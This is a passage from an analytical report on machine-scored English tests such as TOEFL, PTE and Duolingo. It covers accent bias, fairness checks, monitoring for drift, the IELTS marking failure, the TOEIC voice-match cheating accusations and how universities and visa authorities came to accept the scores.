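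That is good news for engines that work in the same way, but the main English tests use speech recognition more directly. Kwako's model received only the words, so it could not mark pronunciation. One of Duolingo's pronunciation features is the recogniser's confidence in its own transcription, so a recogniser that is less confident with Vietnamese accents would lower that feature even if it transcribed every word correctly. In TOEFL's sentence repetition, one feature is the number of words repeated correctly. At the error rates Kwako found, the software would get about one word wrong when an Arabic speaker repeated a 13-word sentence perfectly, and more than three when a Vietnamese speaker did. A recogniser that is given the expected sentence should do much better, as should newer software, but the gap between accents could remain.

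### How small groups limit the evidence

Scoring engines make more mistakes on groups with few training examples, and these small groups are also the hardest for researchers to evaluate. Uehara's fluency scorer combines pauses, speed and a language model's rating. Uehara compared the part based on timing and speech recognition with human ratings for each group of speakers. In the six groups with 18 to 20 people, the correlations ranged from 0.40 for speakers from Taiwan to 0.94 for speakers from Thailand.

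The true figure for Taiwan could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.16 and 0.85, so this apparently serious unfairness may not be real. The other four groups, from Hong Kong, Malaysia, Pakistan and the Philippines, had four people each and gave no stable result. The study can't show whether the scorer treats the groups alike, and Uehara makes no claim either way.

The number of people needed for a useful check is easy to estimate. If engine and human scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.86, the gap between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.86), or 0.53, times the standard deviation of the scores. The margin of error on a group's SMD is then about 1.96 × 0.53 ÷ √n, where n is the number of people in the group.

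| People in the group | Margin of error on the SMD |
|---|---|
| 4 | ±0.52 |
| 20 | ±0.23 |
| 110 | ±0.10 |
| 1,000 | ±0.03 |

A company would need about 110 people per group to estimate the standardized mean difference (SMD) to within 0.10, and about 220 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Duolingo's test-takers speak 148 first languages, and the company evaluated its speaking engine on 1,922 sessions, which would be about 13 per language if they were spread evenly. In practice, the common languages have many more and most others have almost none.

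There are plenty of test-takers but too few human ratings. Duolingo certified 467,174 tests in the year to June 2025, so it could select a few hundred recordings from speakers of each of the 20 or 30 most common languages among its test-takers and pay people to rate them. This would settle questions that a random sample can't.

*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a method that works better when a group has few test-takers. Empirical Bayesian methods generally estimate each group's gap partly from the pattern across all groups, which keeps a few unusual answers from producing an alarming result. But this can also make a small group that the engine treats badly look closer to average than it is.

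Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet whose first language is English, fell short of the required score on the PTE speaking test. The scoring engine may have handled her accent badly, but one result isn't enough to tell that apart from ordinary measurement error.

### When the human ratings are biased

Nearly all of these checks use human ratings as the standard, so they can miss a bias that the engine has learned from its raters. Suppose raters score speakers with a certain accent 0.3 standard deviations lower than they deserve. An engine that copies the raters perfectly has an SMD of zero for that group and passes. A fairer engine that is unaffected by the accent scores the group 0.3 standard deviations higher than the raters do, which exceeds the 0.10 limit. Its developers might then conclude that it is too lenient and retrain it to be as unfair as the raters.

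The companies try to prevent this by choosing and monitoring their raters carefully. ETS accepts raters who learned English as a second language if they pass the same certification test as everyone else. Duolingo selects raters from different countries and language backgrounds, and checks statistically whether any are unusually harsh. Such checks can catch a rater who scores differently from the others, but not a bias that most raters share.

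Kwako's results show how hard it is to tell whether human ratings are biased. A DIF of 0.196 in human scores may mean that raters treated some language groups unfairly, or that those groups really spoke better or worse than their reading and writing suggested. Kwako tried two remedies, both of which can reduce DIF. One penalises a model if it can predict a speaker's background from the answer, and the other constrains its scores so that groups with equal proficiency in other skills get similar speaking marks. But if the groups really do differ in speaking ability, the second remedy would wrongly raise or lower their scores, which would be unfair to everyone else.

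Researchers could test for accent bias by having some raters mark the grammar and vocabulary of a spoken answer from a recording, and others from an accurate transcript. Accent should not affect marks for grammar or vocabulary. If speakers with one accent consistently got lower marks from recordings than from transcripts, the difference would measure the raters' bias, and developers could train the scoring engine on the transcript marks instead.

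### Does a machine treat people more equally?

Test providers often present automated scoring as the remedy for prejudice, because software has no access to a test-taker's face or name and no personal dislikes. This argument is strongest when the alternative is a live interview, as in IELTS, where an examiner meets the test-taker. It is weaker when the alternative is human marking of recorded speech or typed essays, a method ETS used for years, because those raters don't see the test-taker's face either.

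Accent affects a machine's scores even though the machine has no social attitudes of its own. Accent affects these scores through the speech recogniser, pronunciation features, and any comparison with native speakers, such as the one Pearson's engine makes when it measures the lengths of sounds and pauses. A recogniser trained on too little of an accent may also fail to adapt to it, whereas a person can get used to an unfamiliar accent within a few sentences.

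Two examiners may treat the same speaker differently, so an applicant who meets a harsh one can hope for a more lenient one next time. An engine that scores an accent 0.15 standard deviations too low will do so at every attempt and every test centre, for everyone who speaks that way. But this consistency also makes the bias much easier to find than prejudice scattered among hundreds of raters, because anyone with the recordings and some trustworthy ratings can rerun the engine and measure the gap. Gayed notes that a steady offset like Gemma's could be corrected by recalibrating the scores, once researchers knew how much of it was bias. For TOEFL, that would require the original human scores, which ETS holds and has published only as three bands.

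## Finding and correcting wrong results in live use

A scoring engine that passes every check before launch can still produce wrong scores later. The company may update its speech recogniser, people from a new country may start taking the test, or coaches may discover a kind of answer that scores too well. Test providers therefore have to keep comparing the engine's scores with other evidence for as long as the test is in use.

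### What to watch after launch

Suppose the average Speaking score on a test rises by a fifth of a point in three months. The rise may reflect better English or drift, a gradual change in how the scores relate to ability. To help distinguish the two, the provider can run the current engine on a fixed set of old recordings and have people rate a random sample of new answers.

| Engine's scores on the old recordings | Human ratings of new answers | Most likely explanation |
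|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Higher | Test-takers now speak better English |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The engine overrates something new in the answers, such as a template |
| Higher | Unchanged | An update made the engine more lenient |

Human raters' standards can also shift over time, so the provider should mix some previously marked answers in with the new ones and check that the raters still give the same marks.

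Random samples rarely catch faults that affect few people, so providers also look for unusual score patterns. If strong test-takers suddenly start getting one question wrong, its answer key may be faulty. If someone scores very high in Writing and very low in Speaking, the microphone may have failed. A test centre with far more top scores than its neighbours may be helping people cheat. Any of these patterns can have an innocent explanation, so they are only a reason to check the answers.

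Complaints help find wrong scores, but mostly those that are too low, because test takers rarely complain about a score that is too high.

All three companies with scoring engines describe some monitoring. At ETS and Duolingo, people review samples of answers, and Duolingo's staff also check average scores for major groups every week. PTE's double marking regularly gives Pearson scores to compare. The human markers see only the response, not the test-taker's name or photograph.

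However, Pearson also says that a human marker will never mark pronunciation or fluency, so double marking can't reveal drift in those scores. The human ratings Pearson collects to train the engine on new questions could reveal it, if Pearson sets some aside for checking.

These descriptions would be more useful to a university if they included results, such as how often human reviewers disagreed with the engine and how many reported scores the company corrected. A regulator has published figures of this kind for IELTS.

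### The IELTS marking failure

Between August 2023 and September 2025, 62,794 people received wrong IELTS results in listening or reading. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, investigated and fined the University of Cambridge £875,000. Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) describes the case.

Cambridge English, the part of the university that runs the marking, hosts the on-screen test on one computer platform and marks the listening and reading sections on another. The first platform sends each person's answers and a human-written answer key to the second, which compares the answers with the key and returns the marks without using machine learning.

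Two faults arose in this exchange, affecting four types of question in which people choose words from a list to fill gaps in a sentence. The first was that answer keys arrived in the wrong order. If the correct words for three gaps were "harbour", "market" and "library", but the key listed "market" first and "harbour" second, someone with three correct answers would get one mark, while someone who had swapped the first two words would get three. The second was that the marking system, which should have ignored accents and umlauts, in some circumstances gave no mark to a correct answer that contained one.

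| Effect | Number |
|---|---|
| Tests taken in the period | 7,786,614 |
| Tests with wrong marks | 93,865 |
| Tests with wrong marks but no change to any result | 30,649 |
| People whose listening or reading band changed | 62,794 |
| Overall bands corrected upwards | 20,602 |
| Overall bands corrected downwards | 1,115 |
| Tests on which the CEFR level changed | 2,740 |
| Affected people who had taken the British visa version | 1,108 |

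The faults affected about 1.2% of tests. All but two of the corrections to overall bands were half a band.

Cambridge English did not notice the problem until September 2025, when it fixed its error monitoring, and it told Ofqual on 8 September. An independent audit traced the causes to a modernisation of its computer systems that began in June 2019, and Cambridge English accepted that it had made changes without adequate analysis, documentation or testing. It had already had a warning in Ofqual's *Undertaking given by Cambridge Assessment English* (2020), which followed earlier errors in marking keys and incorrect results.

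At first, Cambridge English planned to raise every result that was too low but to lower only some of those that were too high. Ofqual objected that an awarding organisation should normally correct every wrong result, and by 22 October Cambridge English had agreed to do so. It emailed the people affected in November and December, offering each a refund or a free resit. It paid 26,246 refunds, and 1,145 people took the resit. It upheld 24 of 270 complaints and paid compensation for a missed opportunity in two cases.

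The known harm is small for a failure of this size. Cambridge English identified four people whose wrong results had affected their visa eligibility. All four later resat the test and met the requirement. Ofqual saw no evidence of serious harm from other organisations' use of the results, but warned that the data could not fully establish this. Someone whose score was half a band too low may never have applied to the university they wanted, which would leave no decision to trace.

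Ofqual set a lower fine because Cambridge English admitted the breaches and settled. Cambridge English has also spent more than £6 million on compensation, support and repairs. In *Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder* (Camden, 2026), an IELTS spokesperson apologised and said new controls were in place. An undertaking published by Ofqual (2026) requires Cambridge English to report its progress every two months and confirm by 30 October 2027 that it has done what it promised.

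### Why a scoring engine's errors are harder to find

The IELTS failure involved answer keys rather than AI judgement, so it bears only indirectly on scoring engines. Even though every question had a correct answer, Cambridge English took two years to find the errors. Once it found them, it could use those answers to work out exactly which results were wrong and by how much.

Essays have no answer key, so a company has to check an engine's scores against human ratings. Suppose an update made the engine score 1.2% of essays a point too low, and people then re-marked a random 1,000. About 12 of those essays would be affected. But even a good engine often differs from a human rater by a point. If that normally happened on 40% of essays, roughly the rate at which the French engines missed the exact level, the number of disagreements in a sample of 1,000 would typically vary by about 15 by chance.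 The company would have to re-mark about 13,000 essays to have an 80% chance of noticing the change.

Scoring the same stored essays with the old and new versions of the engine would reveal this fault with much less effort, because any difference in scores must come from the update. This test would not help if the essays had changed but the engine had stayed the same.

Correcting the scores would also be harder. The company could run a repaired engine on every stored essay, but many scores would change slightly for reasons unrelated to the fault. It would then have to decide which changes counted as corrections, or pay people to mark the essays again.

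### Louise Kennedy and the limits of a single case

In 2017 Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet with two degrees who had worked in Australia for two years, took PTE Academic because she wanted to settle there permanently. She scored 74 in Speaking but needed 79. She told a news agency that there was "obviously a flaw" in the software if someone with perfect oral fluency couldn't get enough points. The Irish Times' *Irish vet fails oral English test for Australian visa* describes 74 as her mark for oral fluency, but 79 was the minimum for the whole speaking section.

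SBS's *Irish vet fails oral English test for 'impossible' skilled visa application* reports the immigration department's reply that the visa did not require Irish nationals to take an English test. But Kennedy, the vet, needed the result for points. A Proficient score earned 10 points and a Superior score 20. She had 45 points without the test, and only a Superior score would have given her enough.

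Pearson denied that anything was wrong with the test or the software. In The New Daily's *Automated English test for visa applicants fails native speakers* (2017), a Pearson manager said that the government required only 65, that 74 was well within the range for a native speaker, and that automated scoring isn't affected by an examiner's mood or tiredness. Pearson also offered Kennedy a resit.

Pearson's reply implies that a requirement of 79 will exclude some native speakers even if the engine works as intended. That would be as much a problem with how Australia used the score as with the score itself.

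Kennedy's result is weak evidence that the engine misjudged her. If the standard error of measurement for PTE Speaking in 2017 was close to today's 5.75 points, someone with a long-run average of 79 would have scored 74 or less about one time in five. Among people who averaged 85, about 28 in 1,000 would have got a result like Kennedy's, and newspapers would not have written about the rest.

The New Daily also reported a case that is harder to attribute to chance. A nursing student in Melbourne, who was born in Singapore and had read the news on English-language radio there, scored 90 in both Listening and Writing but 62 in Speaking, below the 70 she needed. A person who averaged 80 would score 62 or less only about once in 1,000 sittings. The result could be explained by a faulty microphone or by a scoring engine that handled her accent or way of speaking badly. She asked for a review.

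Two cases that reached the press because they were surprising can't show how often wrong results occur. Pearson could find out by having native speakers with many accents take the test twice and listeners who don't know the scores rate the recordings. If speakers with one accent scored low both times but listeners rated them highly, chance would not plausibly explain the low scores.

### What a re-mark can put right

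A review of a machine's score can mean running the engine again or having a person listen to the recording. Running the same engine on the same recording would normally produce the same score, so it could correct a failed upload but not a misjudgement. A person can correct a misjudgement, but also makes errors.

Based on ETS's published figures, TOEFL's paid human review seems more useful for Speaking, where a single rater comes much closer to the true score than the engine does. In Writing, the rater and the engine are almost equally accurate, so replacing the engine's score with one rater's would do little to improve accuracy. Averaging the two scores would probably work better, because their errors are likely to differ.

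Test-takers lose the right to a review once they ask ETS to send their scores to an institution, so someone who does this immediately and only later learns that a score was too low for the course can't challenge it.

A human re-mark might not help a PTE test-taker in Kennedy's position. Under Pearson's rules, people never mark pronunciation or fluency. If that also applies to reviews, a re-mark could cover only the content of the answers, which people now check anyway. At Duolingo, people don't set language scores in the ordinary process, so a human re-mark of grammar or pronunciation would need a separate procedure.

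IELTS test-takers can request a re-mark, called an Enquiry on Results, or retake a single skill. A re-mark compares one examiner's judgement with another's for speaking and writing, and depends on the answer key for listening and reading. Cambridge English refunded people who had paid for either option because of the marking faults, but their requests had not led it to discover the faults.

A resit gives people who were unlucky another chance, but it does much less for someone whose accent the engine misjudges.

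### Voice recognition and the TOEIC accusations

Software also helps decide whether people cheated. In 2014 the British government began cancelling visas based on software evidence of cheating on the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), another ETS test, which students could use for visa applications at the time.

That February the BBC programme *Panorama* showed impostors taking the speaking test at centres in Britain while the registered candidates stood aside, and staff reading out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The Home Office, which is responsible for immigration, had earlier been concerned about the number of top scores from ETS centres. According to *DK and RK* (2022), a ruling by the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, ETS reported that it had investigated those results and found them genuine, and the Home Office apparently accepted this.

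After the broadcast, ETS used voice recognition software to search the recordings of every TOEIC speaking test since 2011 for voices that appeared under more than one name. Two trained listeners then checked each match independently. The figures come from *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

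| Step | Tests |
|---|---|
| Tests checked, in Britain and abroad | 66,471 |
| Possible cheating flagged by the software | 58,464 |
| Confirmed by the listeners | 33,735 |
| British tests that ETS declared invalid | 33,663 |
| British tests that ETS declared questionable | 22,476 |
| British tests that ETS cleared | 2,222 |

The listeners had at least some doubt about 42% of the software's matches, so acting on the software alone would have meant accusing almost 25,000 more people or tests. An invalid result meant that ETS believed an impostor had taken the test, while a questionable result meant the evidence was weaker, for example that the test centre had many invalid results. The Home Office revoked the visas of people with invalid results when it could confirm who they were. People with questionable results had to take another test and attend an interview if they wanted to extend their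 visas.

ETS had never used voice recognition to detect cheating on TOEIC. It ran no pilot and had no control group of recordings from people known to be honest. Five officials visited ETS in June 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none had expertise in the technology. The Home Office acted on the results for two years before asking an expert to assess them.

By then, an expert engaged by the National Union of Students had suggested the software could be wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. Multiplying these rates gives 6%, or about 2,000 of the invalid British results. That calculation assumes the listeners' mistakes were unrelated to the software's, but a poor recording could cause errors in both.

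The Home Office's expert gave a much lower estimate of the share of people wrongly accused, well under 1%, or fewer than 350 cases. The expert started from a 2% error rate in an ETS pilot with TOEFL and assumed that listeners who had rejected so many matches would have removed most of the remaining errors. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate its listeners were.

Other evidence confirms large-scale cheating. By 2019 courts had convicted 25 people involved in the fraud, and 92% of the invalid tests had scores that indicated fluent English, as one would expect from hired impostors. But the National Audit Office also found results that the Home Office had not investigated. In 100 of the invalid speaking tests, the supposed impostor had scored below the level required for study. ETS had also cleared only 93 people with the highest speaking scores, although a comparable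 test had many more top scorers. Some honest, fluent people may therefore have been wrongly flagged.

At least 11,000 people who had taken TOEIC had left Britain by March 2019, including about 2,500 whom the government removed by force. Some may have left for unrelated reasons. Tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals, of which appellants had won about 3,700 and the Home Office about 5,600. Many appellants won on human rights grounds, such as having a British spouse or child, so their wins do not show whether they cheated. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals that it lost. In 17% of those the appellant proved their innocence, and in 57% the cheating was not proven.

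The tribunals grew more confident in the evidence over time. In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Upper Tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the Home Office's general evidence and decided that the Home Office had not proved dishonesty by the two people accused. By 2022 the tribunal had much more material, and it called the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable", though it accepted that 1% or possibly 3% of the matches might be wrong. At those rates, roughly 340 to 1,000 of the British tests marked invalid would have been wrongly matched. Neither appellant in the 2022 case said that the voice on the recording was their own.

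A correct voice match can still implicate an innocent person. The Upper Tribunal's *Varkey & Joseph* (2024) describes a method in which honest candidates sat the test in one room while impostors took it under their names in a hidden room. The centre sent only the impostors' answers to ETS, and the candidates might never have known. The tribunal considered this possible but not shown to be probable, and found that the man in that case had cheated.

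The cases have continued, and the Home Office challenged an appeal that a claimant won in November 2024. The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS): casework instructions* (2026) say that people whom a tribunal finds did not cheat should generally get six months' permission to stay, during which they must apply for another visa or leave. Those already abroad get a free visa application.

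### Appealing against a cheating flag

Most TOEIC accusations were probably right, partly because cheating was common at the centres involved. The same software's flags would be much less reliable on a test where few people cheat. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 test-takers if a detector caught 60% of those who cheated and wrongly flagged 1% of those who didn't.

| Share of test-takers who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest people flagged | Honest people as a share of those flagged |
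|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,800 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 60 | 99 | 62% |

A detector's error rate does not measure how likely it is that a flagged person cheated. On an ordinary test, a human should investigate a flag before anyone loses a score or a visa because of it.

Companies can also be fined for weak detection. Ofqual fined Pearson £750,000 over serious malpractice by test-takers in an online version of PTE Academic, which the company had introduced in January 2022 because of the pandemic. Companies that offer tests at home are under pressure to catch more cheating while making fewer false accusations.

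People review Duolingo test sessions for cheating, so an appeal could go to a second reviewer who has not seen the first reviewer's decision. If someone loses the marks for an answer because PTE's template detector flagged it, a fair review would have a person judge the answer without seeing the flag.

An accused test taker also needs access to the evidence. At first, ETS did not release TOEIC recordings. It later supplied short voice clips without the data showing when and where the person spoke, and it told one student that it had destroyed their records after two years. An applicant who learns of an accusation only when a visa application fails may need the recording several years after the test.

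## How universities and immigration authorities came to accept the scores

Universities and governments mostly accepted machine-scored English tests before anyone outside the testing companies had published much about how well the scores worked. The amount of evidence available to them varied widely. ETS introduced automated scoring into TOEFL in stages, Pearson relied on it from PTE's launch, and many universities hurriedly adopted Duolingo's test in 2020.

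### TOEFL: engines alongside people, then mostly alone

Universities had accepted TOEFL for decades when ETS began using scoring engines on it. The early changes affected how ETS produced the scores but not the reporting scale, so an admissions office could easily have missed them.

| Date | What changed | Evidence then public | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | E-rater joins one human rater in scoring essays | Studies of e-rater, including the 2001 attempt to fool it; the six-claim validity argument, which dates from when people did the marking | ETS, partly with university researchers |
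| August 2019 | SpeechRater joins one human rater in scoring every speaking answer | Studies of SpeechRater | Mostly ETS |
| January 2026 | On new tasks, an engine's score usually stands alone | The October 2025 manual, with agreement and reliability figures from trials | ETS |

The first two steps carried little risk for test-takers, because a person still scored every answer. They also gave ETS years of useful evidence, with human and machine scores for the same answers from test-takers who had strong reason to look for weaknesses in the engine.

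Only part of that evidence applies to the 2026 test. Of the 13 answers that an engine now scores, only the discussion post had gone through a period of joint marking on TOEFL itself. The email, repeated sentences and interview came from TOEFL Essentials, a much smaller test that will have given ETS some experience of using them with real test takers.

### PTE: a visa test from early on

Pearson, by contrast, scored essays and speech by machine from the start, and human markers took on a regular share of the work only in 2024 and 2025.

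| Date | What changed | Evidence then public | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Pearson launches PTE Academic, with an engine scoring essays and speech | Field tests | Pearson |
| 2011 | Australia accepts PTE for student visas | Field tests and a table of equivalent IELTS scores | Pearson |
| 2014 | Australia accepts PTE for skilled migration | Much the same | Pearson |
| 2020 | Britain accepts PTE Academic UKVI for visas | The above and a 2019 white paper on automated scoring | Pearson |
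| August 2025 | People mark content in seven question types; Australia sets a separate minimum for each skill | A comparison with IELTS based on 1,522 people | Pearson |

Pearson produced or paid for nearly everything in the third column. Visa authorities can ask a company for unpublished evidence, so officials may have seen better evidence than the public has. But little was published on the most important question, how scores on each skill compared with IELTS. Australia set a minimum for each skill, while Pearson's early tables matched only overall scores. For more than ten years, people qualified or failed to qualify for skilled visas under speaking and listening minimums that Australia has since changed by up to 11 points.

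### Duolingo: accepted in an emergency

| Date | What changed | Evidence then public | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Duolingo launches the test, which software scores | In-house research | Duolingo |
| 2020 | Universities, including UCL, accept it while test centres are closed | Very little on university admission | Mainly Duolingo |
| 2023 | Isaacs and colleagues publish the first-year grades of UCL students | The first large British comparison with IELTS and TOEFL entrants | UCL researchers, with Duolingo's money |
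| 2025 | McGehee and Isbell publish the Hawai'i comparison; Duolingo reports acceptance by over 5,900 programmes | Two university studies and a longer technical manual | University researchers and Duolingo |

Packer (2025) reports in *Are standards slipping on English language testing?*, a feature for Times Higher Education, that Duolingo already had a test applicants could take at home when lockdowns closed the test centres. Universities adopted it under temporary emergency policies, although few people had tested its remote supervision.

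Talia Isaacs, the UCL applied linguist who led the study of grades there, told Packer that there was "very limited validity evidence" for using the scores in admissions at the time. Isaacs said universities went ahead because they needed an alternative and this one was ready.

That was a reasonable argument in the spring of 2020. A university that refused the test would have had to turn applicants away or admit them with no test, and a score with little evidence behind it is probably better than no score. The argument no longer applied once the test centres reopened, but many universities kept accepting the test for other reasons.

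Duolingo's test is shorter and cheaper than its older rivals, and applicants do not have to travel to take it. These savings benefit them, especially those who live far from a test centre.

Michael Lynas, Duolingo's UK director, told Packer that universities like being able to recruit from places with few test centres. British universities also depend heavily on international students' fees. Danijela Trenkic, who studies second-language education at the University of York, described a constant temptation to loosen entry requirements "to get more students in".

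**Other universities' example.** Duolingo regularly points out that every Ivy League university accepts its test. This would be strong evidence if each of them had examined the scores independently. But if ten universities accept a test in an emergency and 90 more follow because the first ten did, the company can truthfully report 100 acceptances without any university having checked the scores. The totals can also mislead because it may be unclear whether they count programmes or institutions. Naismith and colleagues count over 5,900 academic programmes that accept the test, while a Duolingo spokesperson has given the same number as institutions. A university with ten participating programmes would add ten to a count of programmes but only one to a count of institutions.

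The PIE News' *New ELT study takes aim at “less traditional” tests* (2025) reports on a study of 50 UK universities by researchers at Dundee and Cambridge. The study found that academics and teachers of academic English cared most about validity and proficiency, while recruitment and admissions staff prioritised cost and access. Karen Ottewell, who runs academic development for international students at Cambridge, told The PIE News that the people who set admissions standards often lack expertise in language testing, and that test companies spend a lot of money marketing to them.

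### Critics, replies and what each side has shown

Much of the recent criticism comes from the same study, which states that many newer tests offer little evidence of comparability "beyond marketing information". Of the staff who responded, 44% called the academic literacy of their international students poor, 47% mixed, and fewer than 10% good.

These answers show that staff are worried about students' English, but not that the newer tests are to blame. Only six of the 50 universities accepted Duolingo's test at the time of the survey, while all 50 accepted IELTS. Michael Goodine, who runs the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, concluded, "Clearly, then, Duolingo isn't the problem". One of Packer's interviewees, an associate professor in London, had the same complaint about students who had entered with 6.5 in IELTS, which uses human examiners to mark speaking and writing.

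Duolingo replied that the study rested on the perceptions of a small group and that four of its five authors had ties to IELTS. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which co-owns IELTS, said the study had been independently peer reviewed and that the researchers had not asked about any particular test. Both replies have some merit. The researchers' ties to IELTS are a reason to read the conclusions carefully, but the survey's main limit is that it collected opinions. Articles in Times Higher Education, apparently referring to this study, have since reported that research shows students who take less traditional tests may struggle more in the classroom. A survey of staff opinion cannot support a claim that strong.

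Duolingo has better evidence than it had in 2020, though less than its statements suggest. The small Hawai'i study found no significant difference in grades, but the larger UCL study found lower grades among Duolingo entrants. Packer also mentions data from the University of Missouri, where graduate students admitted with Duolingo's test performed about as well as those admitted with traditional tests.

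Universities that accept the scores have said little publicly about how they decided to do so. Ruolin Hu, a UCL lecturer whose programmes set high language requirements, told Packer that students who meet them have enough English to study. Hu added that some Chinese students have learned to think carefully before speaking, which lecturers can mistake for weak English. Hu may be right about UCL, but this is an argument for high requirements in general rather than for any one test.

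Some ways of assessing English without AI are also thinly validated. *‘Worrying’ number of unverified English tests accepted in UK* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a Home Office survey which found that 35% of British universities and other providers also use their own tests, and 13% accept letters from recognised employers. A university's own test can be good, but few universities publish reliability figures for theirs. A university that dropped Duolingo's test for lack of evidence and relied on its own interview instead might well have even less evidence for the interview.

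### What ETS knew when the new TOEFL launched

Duolingo's success also affected the older tests. Isaacs told Packer that market pressure had led established companies to create shorter, cheaper tests or to replace tasks with ones that cost less to run and score. ETS's account of its own redesign fits this. Manna and colleagues date the market research behind it to late 2020 and early 2021, while the pandemic was still disrupting test centres. The design team then agreed requirements with ETS's business directors, including the 72-hour deadline for results, which covered automated scoring, so the new tasks had to suit it from the outset.

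ETS published the manual in October 2025, three months before the first test-takers sat the new version. By then, ETS had evidence on the first two of its six claims, that the tasks reflect real language use and that the marks reflect the intended abilities. It had tried out the tasks with learners, consulted a panel of university language-programme administrators, run pilot and field studies, and compared its scoring engines with human raters. The field trial had also produced reliability figures, which are relevant to the third claim, that scores are consistent.

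The manual sets out a research agenda for the remaining claims. ETS calls it a "living document" and intends to add evidence as the test is used. So when universities began receiving the new scores in January 2026, nobody had yet shown that the scores reflect English ability rather than test preparation, that they relate to performance at university, or that they lead to good decisions.

Most of the 13,000 institutions that accept TOEFL probably did not decide separately whether to accept the new test, because it kept the old name. Australia appears to be an exception, since its visa applicants reportedly have to take a separate version.

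### Can this evidence come only from live use?

ETS has a serious argument for launching in this order. Researchers can't study the grades of students admitted with a new test until universities have admitted some. People in a field trial have little to gain from a high score, so they rarely use templates or pay coaches, and a weakness that coaches would find in a month can stay hidden. Rare faults and small language groups are also hard to study until many people have taken the test.

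Delay also has drawbacks, because while a company gathers more evidence, applicants keep taking the old test, which has its own faults and may cost them more. Sara Cushing told Packer that the TOEFL of the 1960s concentrated on grammar and vocabulary, and that universities used it to admit students who could barely write a paragraph. Teachers noticed this and pressed for a better test, which arrived in 2005. Experience with real students can therefore expose a test's gaps, but correcting them can take decades. Cushing expects the same problem to return within about ten years if every test becomes more like Duolingo's.

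The argument for live use is weaker than it looks, for three reasons.

Isaacs and colleagues studied students who entered UCL in autumn 2020 and published the results in 2023. On that timetable, a study of students who enter in autumn 2026 with new TOEFL scores would appear in 2029, after universities had already admitted three intakes using those scores.

Data from live use also leave out the applicants harmed most, those rejected because the engine scored them too low. If it wrongly gives someone 4.0 instead of 4.5 and the university turns that person away, they earn no grades there that could reveal the error. Follow-up studies are therefore much better at finding scores that were too high than scores that were too low.

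Some of this evidence can be collected before a test is in use. ETS could have asked international students already at university to sit the new test and compared their scores with their grades. Earlier studies found an average correlation of 0.23 between test scores and grades, and ETS would have needed about 150 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that size. Volunteers might not try as hard as applicants, and their English will have improved since they arrived, so this would not replace a later study. But it could have revealed a serious problem before launch.

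A company can also reduce the risk during the early years by having a person score each answer too, as ETS did for years with e-rater and SpeechRater. The company would still collect evidence from live tests on how its engine performs, and it would pay for the human scoring itself unless it passed the cost on in the test fee. Human scoring would help most in Speaking, where ETS's engine lags furthest behind human raters.

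IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* argues that institutions need to understand how automated marking affects validity before a company introduces it, and that an automated marker must be at least as accurate as a highly trained examiner. TOEFL's speaking engine would not meet that standard. IELTS has an obvious commercial reason to propose the standard, but a university with no test to sell could reasonably ask for it too.

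The live-use defence is weaker for Duolingo than for ETS, because Duolingo's test had been running for four years before the pandemic. Universities that accepted it early could have compared those students' grades with other students', but Packer notes that large-scale data on how Duolingo entrants perform became available only recently. The data came from widespread use, so universities had widely accepted the test before the data existed.

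### Britain's plan for a fully remote visa test

The British government now faces a similar choice on a larger scale. Applicants for most British visas that require proof of English must take an approved test in person, at one of 268 centres in 142 countries. The Home Office wants to replace the approved tests with a single test of its own, the Home Office English Language Test (HOELT). Universities will still be able to choose their own tests for student visas, according to Packer, so the change will mainly affect people who come to work, join family or settle.

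| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Home Office begins consulting suppliers on a contract worth an estimated £1.13 billion |
| April 2025 | The estimate falls to £680 million |
| September 2025 | The Home Office proposes remote testing as the main method, with test centres where that isn't feasible |
| January 2026 | The tender notice asks for a "fully remote" service worth £816 million including VAT |
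| 17 March 2026 | The IELTS partners announce that they will not bid |
| 6 May 2026 | Cambridge English publishes a report on remote testing |
| 20 July 2026 | Deadline for final bids |
| 16 November 2026 | Planned date for choosing the supplier |
| Late 2027 or early 2028 | Planned launch |

The £816 million (£680 million before VAT) covers up to eight years, from December 2026 to November 2034 if the Home Office uses every extension. The PIE News (2025) reported the earlier fall in the estimate. The minister Mike Tapp told Parliament in a written answer that HOELT would be one of the first primarily remote language testing services for any government (Home Office, *Visas*, 2026). Australia, by contrast, barred remote and at-home tests for migrants in August 2025, according to the news report *Moving English tests for migrants online risks criminal abuse, providers warn*.

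When it withdrew its bid, IELTS (2026) said that decisions about who may live in Britain require "the highest trust in assessment outcomes", and that fully remote tests struggle to meet that standard consistently. Times Higher Education's *IELTS pulls Home Office bid over remote testing security fears* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the plan relied on "unproven technologies and practices". In the same article, Susan Kinnear, deputy vice-principal at the University of Dundee, said that a digital-first approach needs outcomes that independent research can fully verify. Two other large exams, for accountants and for American law schools, had recently dropped online testing because of cheating.

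In the Cambridge report *Remotely delivered language assessment*, Lee, Isbell and Kremmel argue for a stricter look at when to use remote tests, though they write that they are not arguing against remote testing itself. Remote tests save travel and reach people who live far from a test centre. They are also more vulnerable to malpractice, and software that watches for cheating may wrongly flag people from groups underrepresented in its training data.

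Lee and colleagues propose six principles, covering the abilities tested, security, consistent conditions, human involvement, fair access, and comparable scores between remote and in-person versions. They want AI "to assist, not replace, human judgement", particularly in high-stakes and legally regulated settings. Recorded prompts can suit some purposes, they accept, but limit how well a speaking test can assess interaction, which matters for university admission. As an alternative, they describe video calls with a human examiner, which IELTS already offers. According to Times Higher Education's *Remote English language testing ‘not yet fit for purpose’* (2026), the report recommends keeping test centres as the preferred method for now.

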